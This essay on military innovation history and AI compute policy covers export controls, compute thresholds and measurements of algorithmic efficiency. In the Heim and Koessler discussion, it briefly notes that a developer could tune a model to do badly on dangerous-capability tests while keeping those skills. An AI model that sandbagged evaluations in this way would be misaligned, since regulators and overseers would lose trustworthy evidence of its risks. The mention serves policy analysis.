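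About twenty radar stations were working when war began in September 1939. Days later, a false alarm led British fighters to shoot down two of their own aircraft. Fighter Command, which ran the air defences, had most of a year to correct such faults before the main German attack. In the summer of 1940, about five and a half years after the first demonstration, the German air force failed to defeat Fighter Command by day. The system was much less useful at night, when pilots could not see the bombers even if a controller brought them close, and German aircraft bombed British cities heavily that winter.

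Germany also had good radar in 1940, but it had not yet built a system comparable to Britain's for using radar to control fighters. Britain's advantage was therefore largely organisational.

### The US Army's Pentomic divisions

After the Korean War, many American planners expected both sides to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield in the next major war. Engineers were making warheads small enough for artillery and short-range rockets. President Eisenhower's administration relied on nuclear bombers to deter the Soviet Union and cut the army from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 by the end of the decade. A nuclear role offered the army a way to stay relevant.

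The army had only test explosions and exercises to learn from, because nobody had fought a ground war with nuclear weapons on both sides. Its planners reasoned that a large formation would be an easy target. From 1956 the army replaced the three regiments in each infantry division with five smaller battle groups, which could spread out to survive and come together to attack. The new divisions were called "Pentomic", a combination of "atomic" and the Greek word for five.

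Plummer (2025) writes in *The Case for Caution* that the battle groups were too small for prolonged fighting and that the scattered command posts could not direct them properly. The army began to replace the design in the early 1960s and finished in 1964. Plummer says the episode lasted nearly a decade, during which the army was less ready for the wars it might have to fight. He is a former army officer who uses the case to argue against reorganising American forces around AI, so he has a reason to stress the damage.

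The United States kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe for decades, contrary to his claim that it soon abandoned them. The army did give up the Pentomic division, the organisation it had built for these weapons. No battle ever tested the division, and the case that it failed depends mainly on the army's own decision to drop it.

### British armour in North Africa

In Kuo's main case of harmful innovation, the British army had learned by the end of the First World War to break through trench defences by combining infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft. Afterwards, a group of tank officers and writers came to believe that fast tanks could win almost alone by driving around the enemy and attacking the headquarters and supplies in the rear. They also claimed that tanks would need fewer soldiers and less money, which appealed to an army that had shrunk from 3.5 million men to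 350,000 within two years of the armistice and still had to police an empire that had grown.

The army tested the idea in exercises. In 1927, an experimental mechanised force tried to seize high ground, but an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928, the same division, with some tanks and guns of its own, held a mechanised force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate. In 1934, a mobile force had three days to break through and destroy supply and command centres. Its opponents blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns and defeated it.

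Supporters of the tank had an answer each time. Basil Liddell Hart, their best-known writer, complained that umpires marked anti-tank guns with flags, which cost much less than real guns and so made them seem more plentiful than they would be in war. After 1934 tank officers blamed the general in charge. Some of their objections were reasonable, because the army lacked suitable vehicles and the director of the 1928 exercises admitted planning them to expose the force's limitations. But poor equipment was a reason to trust the trials less whether or not their results favoured tanks, and the army went ahead anyway. Its last pre-war armoured division had one infantry battalion, while four later became standard.

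Kuo follows the results through the desert war against German and Italian forces. British tanks failed to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk in May and June 1941. They succeeded that winter but lost a great many tanks, and in June 1942 the British lost both the battle of Gazala and Tobruk. German commanders repeatedly drew the tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns, so the French generals had not been foolish to trust that weapon. Artillery could have suppressed the guns, but the British had not trained theirs to work with fast tanks.

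From July 1942 the British army went back to concentrated artillery fire and infantry that could defend itself. Before the second battle of El Alamein, General Montgomery retrained his army for nearly two months in methods close to those of 1918. He predicted a battle of ten to twelve days and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted twelve days, and there were 13,110 casualties. The army had spent about fifteen years, counting from the first trials, on the doctrine that these methods replaced, and it took about sixteen months of fighting to abandon it.

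Better methods were only part of the reason for the recovery. At El Alamein the British also had about twice as many men and tanks as their opponents, including new American tanks. Kuo replies that they had outnumbered the Germans in most of the earlier battles too and still lost. The label is harder to defend, because *Book Review*, on a history of the army titled *Victory to Defeat*, describes the central failure as never having developed a force for mechanised warfare with all arms. Kuo and the book agree about what was missing in 1941 but disagree about why, since on the book's account the army had done too little.

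### HMS Dreadnought and the value of an existing fleet

The battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, was a new technology that reduced the value of what the leading power already owned. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier British battleships usually had four, and its turbine engines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than they were. It made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had more of them than any other country. Critics at the time complained that the navy had thrown away its lead and given Germany a chance to compete from an equal start.

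The navy's best defence of the *Dreadnought* was that other countries would soon have built similar ships anyway. The United States had already authorised battleships armed mainly with heavy guns, and Japan had begun one. By moving first, Britain could use its large shipyards, which had built the *Dreadnought* in little more than a year. Germany had to redesign its ships and enlarge the Kiel Canal to fit them, and it finished the canal work only in 1914. When war broke out that summer, Britain had about twenty of the new battleships in service and Germany about fifteen.

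Britain had therefore kept its lead, though with a smaller margin and after an expensive race. The shock devalued its existing fleet but left it with the yards, money and trained workers to build another. If Britain had waited, its old ships would have kept their nominal value for a year or two, but it might have lost its head start in the new type.

### Conditions that separated success from failure

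The successes differed from the failures in how people responded to bad results, not in whether they held experiments. Reeves changed the way a carrier's deck worked after war games showed the value of a large strike, and Fighter Command improved its procedures after its early mistakes. The British army also ran several armour trials, which exposed the right problems. But the tank enthusiasts found a reason to dismiss each defeat, and the head of the army sided with them.

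Trials were also more informative when an organisation knew what problem it had to solve. The US Navy spent two decades planning for a war with Japan across the Pacific, and Fighter Command had to stop bombers from reaching British cities. The British army, by contrast, had to prepare for a European war, colonial revolts and unrest at home. Its reformers offered the tank as an answer to all three, a claim too broad for any single exercise to test.

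The US Navy kept ordering battleships while it learned to use carriers, and Fighter Command added radar to an existing warning network. The US Army, in its Pentomic reform, and the British armoured divisions gave up proven ways of fighting before anyone knew whether the replacements worked. But the French army and the Admiralty also kept their old methods, and they lagged. Keeping an old capability therefore protects against premature change but does not prevent lag.

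Career paths are just as ambiguous, because promoting a new method's supporters helps it survive whether or not it is a good one. Career paths helped American naval aviators, but the Royal Tank Corps also gave its officers a route to promotion. Percy Hobart, who wanted tanks to operate almost independently, became both inspector of the corps and commander of its brigade.

A shortage of money seems to matter mainly in combination with other pressures. The British army of the 1920s and the American army of the 1950s were losing resources when they made their gambles, while spending on British air defence was rising. But the US Navy had tight budgets for much of the interwar period, and the German army was short of nearly everything until the 1930s. Neither had to take on many new commitments at the same time, which fits Kuo's theory.

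In the two cases of lag, useful knowledge existed but did not reach the decision-makers in a form they accepted. The shipping figures were in another ministry, and the French proposals for armoured divisions were tied to a political quarrel. The harm from delay depended on how long the alternative took to build. The Admiralty could test a convoy with ships it already had and expand the system within months. France had to create armoured divisions, train them and give them radios, and could not do so in the eight months between the invasion of Poland and the German attack. An organisation that needs a long time to build an alternative has to act on weaker evidence than one that can change quickly.

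### Hindsight and the selection of cases

These conditions partly reflect hindsight. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Britain nearly went to war over Czechoslovakia, only five radar stations were working and few squadrons had modern fighters. If war had begun then and London had suffered badly, historians might now cite British air defence as a case of lag, although the air force would have made the same decisions up to that point. In the French case, Germany first planned its main attack through Belgium and the Netherlands, where Gamelin expected it, and Shuster notes that Hitler rejected this plan as too predictable. If the Germans had kept to it and advanced more slowly into the strongest Allied armies, methodical battle might now have a much better reputation.

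Critics of official doctrine could also be right about one thing and unreliable on others. Passmore reports that many French officers who disliked rigid rules took up radiesthesia, a form of divining, and tried to detect troop movements with pendulums. The general commanding on the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications, circulated a list of practitioners to his subordinates. Historians remember de Gaulle because armoured divisions worked, but a French official in 1935 had to pick him out from other equally confident people without that hindsight.

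The choice of cases also adds bias. Famous examples come mostly from great victories and disasters, which tend to have many causes, and seven cases are too few to separate the effects of money, threats, leadership and luck. Writers also choose examples to suit an argument. Scholars of innovation long collected successes, while Plummer lists the Pentomic division alongside later failures such as Future Combat Systems, a cancelled US Army modernisation programme that cost tens of billions of dollars. Kuo gives reasons for choosing the desert campaign from February 1941 to November 1942, but his dates leave out Britain's earlier victory over a much larger Italian army.

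Sensible refusals to change are the hardest cases to find, because nothing memorable follows from them. Kuo mentions two in passing. The German army considered relying on a small, fast professional force, but lost confidence in the idea after France occupied the Ruhr in 1923. It also considered defending the country with guerrillas, but gave that up after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. Nobody has counted how often armed forces looked at a promising idea and rightly turned it down, so we can't tell from the well-known cases whether lag or premature change is the more common mistake.

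## Four positions on compute after efficiency gains

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Some conclude that an advantage in chips, or a law with thresholds set in FLOP, soon loses its value. Several American think tanks argue instead that better algorithms make a large stock of chips worth more. Legal scholars and policy researchers defend compute as a rough way to choose which models to inspect, and some military writers think that putting AI to use matters more than owning the most hardware.

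The camps overlap, since Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, co-wrote three works across them: the paper that explains how efficiency gains can help the leader, a defence of chip export controls, and a defence of legal thresholds. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among works by unconnected authors.

### Compute as a wasting asset

One position holds that compute is a wasting asset, meaning that it loses value over time, as a lease does. On this view, better algorithms let a rival do with a few chips what once took many, so neither a hardware lead nor a rule based on hardware lasts long.

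The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied the idea to law in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She examined the two best-known compute thresholds of the time, 10^26 FLOP in an American executive order and 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and found that neither government had explained why it chose its number.

Her main premise is that the link between compute and capability is unstable. Developers were getting more capability from each operation by cleaning their data, training small models on the outputs of large ones, and letting models use tools or reason in steps. Much of that work adds little or nothing to the FLOP count. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

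These comparisons use parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much text takes about the same compute. So when a small model outperforms a large one, its developer did not necessarily use less compute, although the result does show that size is a poor guide to performance.

Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict the scale at which a danger would appear, which a regulator must know to set a threshold. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, reliably predict only pretraining loss. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly smoothly with scale, others erratically. The executive order had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its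 predecessors.

Part of Hooker's essay is now dated. When she wrote it, she could object that no deployed model had reached the American threshold, but President Trump revoked the order containing that threshold when he took office in 2025. Her main argument does not depend on the order. By April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the erosion of thresholds by better algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Hooker would be wrong if compute continued to predict danger well, with new dangerous capabilities appearing first in the largest training runs and remaining rare below the threshold.

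*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses DeepSeek's models to argue against export controls. It argues that engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, whereas DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to use fewer. It also predicts that Chinese manufacturers will learn to make advanced chips, giving China both the chips and the more efficient methods. American controls might then have sped up the progress they were meant to slow. The commentary instead recommends outpacing China through domestic investment and light regulation.

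The commentary makes this claim conditional on DeepSeek's reported costs being accurate. Even if they are, one efficient company does not establish the causal claim. That would require Chinese engineers to have found savings they would have missed with unrestricted access to chips, and those savings to be worth more than the models they could not train for lack of chips. Comparing efficiency gains at companies with and without restricted access would be a fairer test.

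Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist, made a military version of the argument in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He uses "idea fluidity" to describe how quickly algorithms spread through open publications, downloadable models and researchers who move between countries. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine states have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get. AI chips are commercial goods, and AI methods are shared in far more detail, as technical reports and finished models. Dotterrer puts open-weight models only three months behind the leaders and says that leading capabilities reach consumer hardware within a year.

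He still thinks compute matters. If everybody has the same recipe, he writes, "every organization still needs its own kitchen". He argues that a discovery quickly loses its value, while hardware, engineers and organisation become the main sources of advantage. He thinks the American lead in hardware is shrinking for other reasons. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters mainly used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity.

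*The Closing Window* accepts that compute is becoming less effective as a means of control and concludes that governments should use it sooner. Its author, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, asks how long governments will be able to halt or slow AI development. He considers a plan that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and have countries check on each other. Algorithmic progress would gradually undermine this plan, and he considers that progress almost impossible to reverse. He therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research for the plan to hold for more than a few months.

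Barnett wants governments to prepare while dangerous training still needs hardware that inspectors can find. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, and steering small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips, all of which he considers fairly cheap today.

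Brookings and Barnett agree that compute is becoming a weaker policy lever but disagree about how governments should respond. Barnett's answer depends on timing. His plan would come too late if small groups could already train dangerous models on unmonitored hardware, and it would be less urgent if efficiency gains slowed sharply. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which supports his call for caution but also makes it hard to check his claim that governments still have time.

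### Compute as the deciding advantage

The opposite view is based on a model by Pilz and colleagues, in which efficiency gains spread existing capabilities (the access effect) and also improve what the leader can do (the performance effect). The paper follows three kinds of developer: a large company that spends heavily to reach new capabilities, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals and small research groups. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, followed by the moderate spenders and then the individuals and small groups, by which time the large company has moved on to newer capabilities.

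As an invented example, suppose Capability X takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP with base-year methods, and efficiency triples every year for everybody. A large company with 10^26 FLOP reaches X after one year. A smaller company with 10^24 FLOP needs a 300-fold gain, which takes a little over five years, and a research group with 10^22 FLOP needs more than nine years. When the smaller company trains its model, the large company is training with the equivalent of 3 × 10^28 base-year FLOP, still a hundred times as much as the smaller company.

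The company keeps its hundredfold advantage in compute, but how long its lead lasts depends on the rate of progress. If the leader has R times the follower's compute and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level when g^L = R. The delay in years is therefore:

L = ln R ÷ ln g

With R = 100 and g = 3, the follower is 4.2 years behind. With g = 10, it is two years behind, although the leader still has a hundred times the compute. An export control that doubled the compute gap would add about seven and a half months to the delay at g = 3 and less than four months at g = 10. As g rises, the leader can therefore keep the same multiple of compute while everyone else has less time to prepare before its capabilities spread.

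Pilz and colleagues first assumed that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares efficiency gains equally and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. They then dropped each assumption. Budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, so the largest investors were extending their lead. Companies also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes widen the leader's advantage, although released or stolen model parameters narrow it by giving followers a trained model without the cost of training it.

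A small lead can still matter a great deal in uses where only relative performance counts. The paper's examples are automated share trading, where the slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where one side must lose.

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim applied the model to DeepSeek, writing that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use its discoveries to train more powerful models. They also objected to judging a company's needs by the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. Developers try many methods and discard most of them before the final run, and DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began. Reasoning models also need compute after training, to serve users and to generate data for the next model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the embargo on advanced chips was the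 company's main constraint.

Lin and Heim answered the claim that scarcity breeds innovation by asking why the companies with the fewest chips do not lead the field. This reply is only partly convincing, because Brookings claimed that scarcity makes engineers more efficient, which could be true even if companies with more chips still build the best models. Lin and Heim are more convincing when they argue that a shortage of chips also limits how many ideas a company can test, and so how many efficient methods it can find.

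The best-known analogy for this position comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), which argues that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That follows only if drivers have enough extra journeys to make. If they drive no farther than before, they need a tenth of the petrol and oil loses value. In AI, the extra journeys would be harder tasks, more users and more machine-generated training data. The think tank expects demand for all of these to grow, and does not expect it to reach a limit soon enough to matter.

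It also expected hundreds or thousands of open models to match the leading systems of 2024. It therefore conceded, as other supporters of compute might not, that any safety law which tries to control the release of such models will probably fail. On this view, export controls can preserve an American lead even though licensing cannot contain a capability once it is a year or two old.

Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, calls compute the main unit of measurement in the technological contest between the United States and China. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China fewer than 5 million. But he thinks national totals are misleading, because China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the Americans. He judged that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the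 biggest American clusters when he wrote, and perhaps keep pace for some time afterwards. In his view, export controls would succeed later, when training one leading model takes millions of chips and a mix of smuggled, older and domestically made chips is no longer enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation uses a different test. It thinks one excellent Chinese model, or even one leading laboratory, would prove little, because the controls are meant to limit the computing power of China's whole AI industry. If a Chinese company caught up with its American rivals, Harithas would therefore count that as a failure of the controls, but the foundation might not. Unless supporters of a compute-centred strategy say in advance which outcome they are trying to prevent, they can fit almost any result to their theory.

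They also asked for patience. The foundation pointed out in January 2025 that the stricter chip rules dated only from October 2023 and that new chips take two or three years to develop and ship. It predicted a clear and growing American lead as Chinese stockpiles aged. This defence was reasonable at the time, but it gets weaker each year. The decision to allow H200 sales also makes the prediction harder to test, because a strong Chinese model could now be the result of relaxing the controls rather than a sign that they don't work.

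*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models mathematically how growth in AI time horizons depends on compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The paper assumes that developers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, as well as for training. Under this assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons, and better algorithms would depend on compute more than they replace it. The paper calls the assumption contestable because it rules out a loop in which AI systems keep improving AI software without extra chips.

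Slower growth in compute would also weaken Harithas's long-term case, which depends on present trends continuing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts such a slowdown, because very large projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before they pay for the next one. If the largest training runs stop growing quickly, a country with fewer chips has more time to assemble enough of them.

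Harithas writes that a Chinese breakthrough in algorithms that need much less compute could completely defeat his position. The breakthrough would have to stay secret, at least for a while, because American companies could otherwise run the same algorithms on more chips. If developers with little compute repeatedly reached new capabilities first, that would be better evidence against his position than any number of cheap copies of existing capabilities.

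### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Compute is useful to a regulator if it helps find the models worth examining, even if it doesn't determine who leads. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with pretraining loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a crude proxy for risk. They conclude that a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the authorities and test the model, and that the test results should determine which safety measures the developer must keep.

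Regulators in other fields also use thresholds that are easy to measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform of that size may be harmless, but officials can count users more easily than they can measure harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment.

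Compute also tracks how much a developer can spend. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in computing and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $7 million. A company that can pay for the run can usually pay for the tests, and most universities and start-ups stay below the threshold.

They replied to Hooker that her essay lacked nuance about the purpose of a threshold and about the laws that already used one. They accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, which is what much of her evidence shows. They also distinguish progress from evasion. At any given time, a developer who cuts compute to escape the law gets a weaker model, whereas one who tunes a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills can keep those skills in the model. Better algorithms do lower the compute needed, but they do so over years and for all developers.

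The reply answers some of Hooker's objections better than others. A developer whose harmless model is caught by the filter pays for some unnecessary tests, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, the duty to test never arises. Efficiency gains make such misses more common, and carefully examining the models that cross the threshold cannot correct them. European law partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. However, officials must first notice the model, which the threshold was supposed to make easy.

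The Institute for Law & AI takes a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, where it calls the threshold a filter and a trigger that needs a mechanism for updating. It also describes a use for compute that requires no fixed number. In a negligence case, a court may have to decide whether a company could have foreseen the harm its model caused. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so a very large training run would be evidence that the company should have expected harm. A judge can weigh that evidence against the methods in use at the time, so it does not go out of date the way a statutory threshold does.

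Compute thresholds will always miss some dangerous systems. Researchers once had MegaSyn, a drug-design program, search for the most toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised systems like this can take so little compute to train that any threshold low enough to catch them would also catch much ordinary research.

Supporters of the filter want officials to revise the threshold, but they disagree about the direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while growth in the number of models above it is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which may be more than a regulator can supervise. But better algorithms should make the new models at least as capable as those the law was written for. Raising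 the threshold makes sense if experience has shown that such capabilities do little harm, or if the regulator's staff can't keep up, though in that case the government is accepting more risk to reduce the workload.

Heim and Koessler said their filter would stop being useful if scaling laws no longer held or if pretraining came to matter less to a model's final capabilities. They expected any such change to be gradual, and doubted that later improvements would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Reasoning models have cast doubt on that judgement, since developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every threshold regime it surveys attaches duties to training compute and none to inference. It lists several ways to build a leading model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model,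 reusing parts of existing ones and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. It still treats the threshold as a useful first screen, and objects only that it cannot govern what happens after training.

Even if this position is right in theory, it would fail in practice if governments did not revise their compute thresholds or carry out the later tests. A crude filter is defensible as a first step, but without the later steps the law relies on compute alone, which Hooker and her critics agree it should not do.

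### Adoption and organisation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supplied much of the historical argument for looking beyond compute. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he distinguishes between leading a new industry and spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through an economy. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more in productivity. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American industry, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan later challenged American companies in electronics but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

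Applied to AI, the argument implies that what matters is how hospitals, factories and government offices use models, and how many people can make them useful there. A country could own the largest data centres and still gain less than a rival that used slightly older models everywhere. But Ding's evidence concerns economic growth over decades, so it cannot show who would gain a military advantage within a few years.

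The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* makes the military case, describing the rivalry with China as an "adoption contest". The Chinese government brings together universities, private companies and the armed forces so that commercial techniques can move quickly into military purchasing and then training. The article cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese armed forces in 2023 and 2024. Most of the work centred on state companies and military research institutes, but many less traditional suppliers also won contracts. The notices show what the Chinese armed forces bought, though they are weaker evidence of how well their units use it.

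The article examines an American strategy from early 2026 that is meant to force AI adoption through a large bureaucracy. The strategy names seven leading projects and gives every military department and command thirty days to propose at least three projects that copy their approach. A board meets monthly to remove obstacles and can waive rules not required by statute. The institute expects the plan to fail if offices refuse to share data or accept one another's security approvals. It also warns that widely shared data gives spies more to steal, and that the armed forces could become dependent on a few AI companies.

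The plan treats delay as the main danger, which is a sensible response to doctrinal lag. But it also sets short deadlines and weakens the offices that might object, both of which Kuo associates with premature change. The institute recognises this and recommends that every waiver come with continuing tests and records that auditors can check.

Dotterrer supports the emphasis on adoption with an example that Rosen would have recognised. The US Army sends selected officers to study machine learning and then has them apply it to military problems. He cites another officer's finding that they do worse in promotion than the rest of the army, because the four-year programme takes up time they should have spent in the posts that lead to higher rank. Ambitious officers therefore have a reason to avoid the training. More data centres would not solve that problem, nor would they help a ship or a forward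 base that has lost its connection and must run its models on whatever hardware it carries.

This position depends on both sides having models of similar quality. If a new model could do something decisive and its owner kept it from rivals for two years, their rapid adoption of weaker models might not make up the difference. Compute can also limit adoption. An army that wants AI in every headquarters needs chips to run it, so a shortage of hardware may explain what looks like organisational slowness. The American strategy itself lists compute among the country's advantages. The position would be strongest if armed forces with similar models and enough chips still got very different results from them.

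### Where the positions really disagree

The dispute over export controls and data centres is mainly about who captures an efficiency gain. Brookings expects a shortage of chips to push Chinese engineers towards the most efficient methods. Dotterrer expects good methods to reach everybody soon, while the Foundation for American Innovation expects whoever owns the most chips to gain the most from those methods. Dotterrer and the foundation can both be right, since the leader can keep its hundredfold advantage in compute while the follower's delay shrinks from four years to two. The answer then depends on whether a government needs a lasting lead or only enough time to prepare, and on how much more large training runs gain from new methods than small ones do.

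People on every side say rules should keep up with technology, but they differ on whether officials can manage it. Heim and Koessler rely on regular revision. Hooker doubts it will happen, because a policy is hard to change once a government has adopted it. RAND defends export controls but complains that American officials took almost a year to correct a mistake they had noticed within a month.

Whether better rules are possible depends partly on their purpose. Hooker would have the threshold adjust automatically and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler answer that most of those measures are hard to take before training and easier to manipulate than compute. Barnett cares less about the exact threshold than about whether inspectors can still find the chips. The Foundation for American Innovation expects capabilities to spread whatever the rule is, and would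 put the effort into defences instead.

The writers also disagree about which historical comparison applies. Hooker compares compute thresholds with Soviet five-year plans, which rewarded factories for quantity and led to plenty of goods nobody wanted. Her point is close to Rosen's about armies that measure the wrong thing. The Foundation for American Innovation recalls that the United States answered the first Soviet satellite by founding NASA, not by lifting its controls on satellite equipment. Dotterrer uses a comparison with the atomic bomb to show how little AI resembles earlier arms races.

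The owner of an AI chip can usually run a new algorithm on it as soon as somebody publishes the method. The Royal Navy could not turn its old battleships into dreadnoughts after one new ship, HMS *Dreadnought*, made the whole fleet second-rate. The comparison therefore gives less support than it might seem to the idea that compute is a wasting asset, and the difference favours those who want more chips. It does not help the case for a compute threshold, because the threshold stays the same until a government changes it.

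## How large efficiency gains are and who benefits from them

A hundredfold lead in compute may last four years or only two, depending on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published estimates of that rate differ widely, so the dispute over whether compute loses value over time is partly about measurement. These calculations also assume that a better method helps everyone equally, which recent experiments have called into question.

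### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues based their 2024 estimate on 230 language models. Of these, 103 were transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. Most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size, the amount of text it trained on and its year of publication. When newer models reached the same loss with less compute, the researchers attributed the difference to better algorithms. On this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

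The newest models were usually also the largest, so the equation may not fully separate the effect of date from the effect of compute. It would then attribute to algorithms some of the progress that came from extra compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an analysis which suggests that correcting for this could cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten. Over a decade, a correction of that size would lower the annual rate only from 2.8 to about 2.2.

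Statistical error of this kind can't explain the range of 3 to 60 times a year in *The Closing Window*. If efficiency rose sixtyfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in under seven months, and a hundredfold lead in compute would equal little more than a year of efficiency gains.

Estimates of efficiency gains depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining loss, while the range in *The Closing Window* refers to the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Capability also rises when developers improve reinforcement learning or let a model reason for longer, and pretraining loss doesn't capture these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The rate of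 progress is very high if measured over the single year of that change, but the same jump adds a factor of only 1.6 a year when averaged over five years.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on whether they include better training data, and those that do will be higher than those that cover only the design of the model. One research team claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency from a carefully filtered collection of web text, but most of the older collections it tested were within a factor of three of one another. Gains also vary by field. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

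The high and low figures can therefore both be right, because they measure different things. The rate for capability is the relevant one for a law meant to catch dangerous models, but it is harder to estimate.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team based at MIT, began as an attempt to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. The team took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested five kinds of component, including the rule for adjusting parameters during training and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of the modern versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each.

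Together with the change from a recurrent network to a transformer, these improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team then included other researchers' estimates for innovations it had not tested, such as better data and designs that use only part of the model for each word. This brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

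The team repeated the main comparison using models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that the change to an early transformer gave a 352-fold efficiency gain at that scale.

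They found one other large scale-dependent gain. In 2020 an influential study advised developers to use most of their extra compute to train bigger models. In 2022 another study, known as Chinchilla, found that they should increase the amount of training text as fast as model size. This correction hardly matters for small models but improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. All the remaining innovations added a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400, much closer to the original 22,000.

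A developer training with 10^16 FLOP would have become about 20 times more efficient over the same period, which is less than the 32-fold improvement the team attributes to ten years of better hardware. If the efficiency gain rises steadily with scale between these two points, a developer with a hundred times as much compute gets a gain about five times as large. Measured by the compute that 2012 methods would need, its hundredfold lead becomes about five hundredfold.

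These figures rely on extrapolating a trend from very small models to runs far larger than any the team carried out. A slightly different slope would change the factor of 352 a great deal, and few people have tried to optimise recurrent networks at large scale. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

This result is also weaker evidence about future shocks than it might seem. The transformer dates from 2017 and the Chinchilla correction from 2022, and any serious developer, large or small, can now use both. When the team removed several later improvements from a modern transformer, the model lost about the same proportion of its efficiency at every size they tested, so those improvements had helped large and small developers about equally. A new invention would favour the largest companies if it resembled the transformer, but not if it resembled most later improvements.

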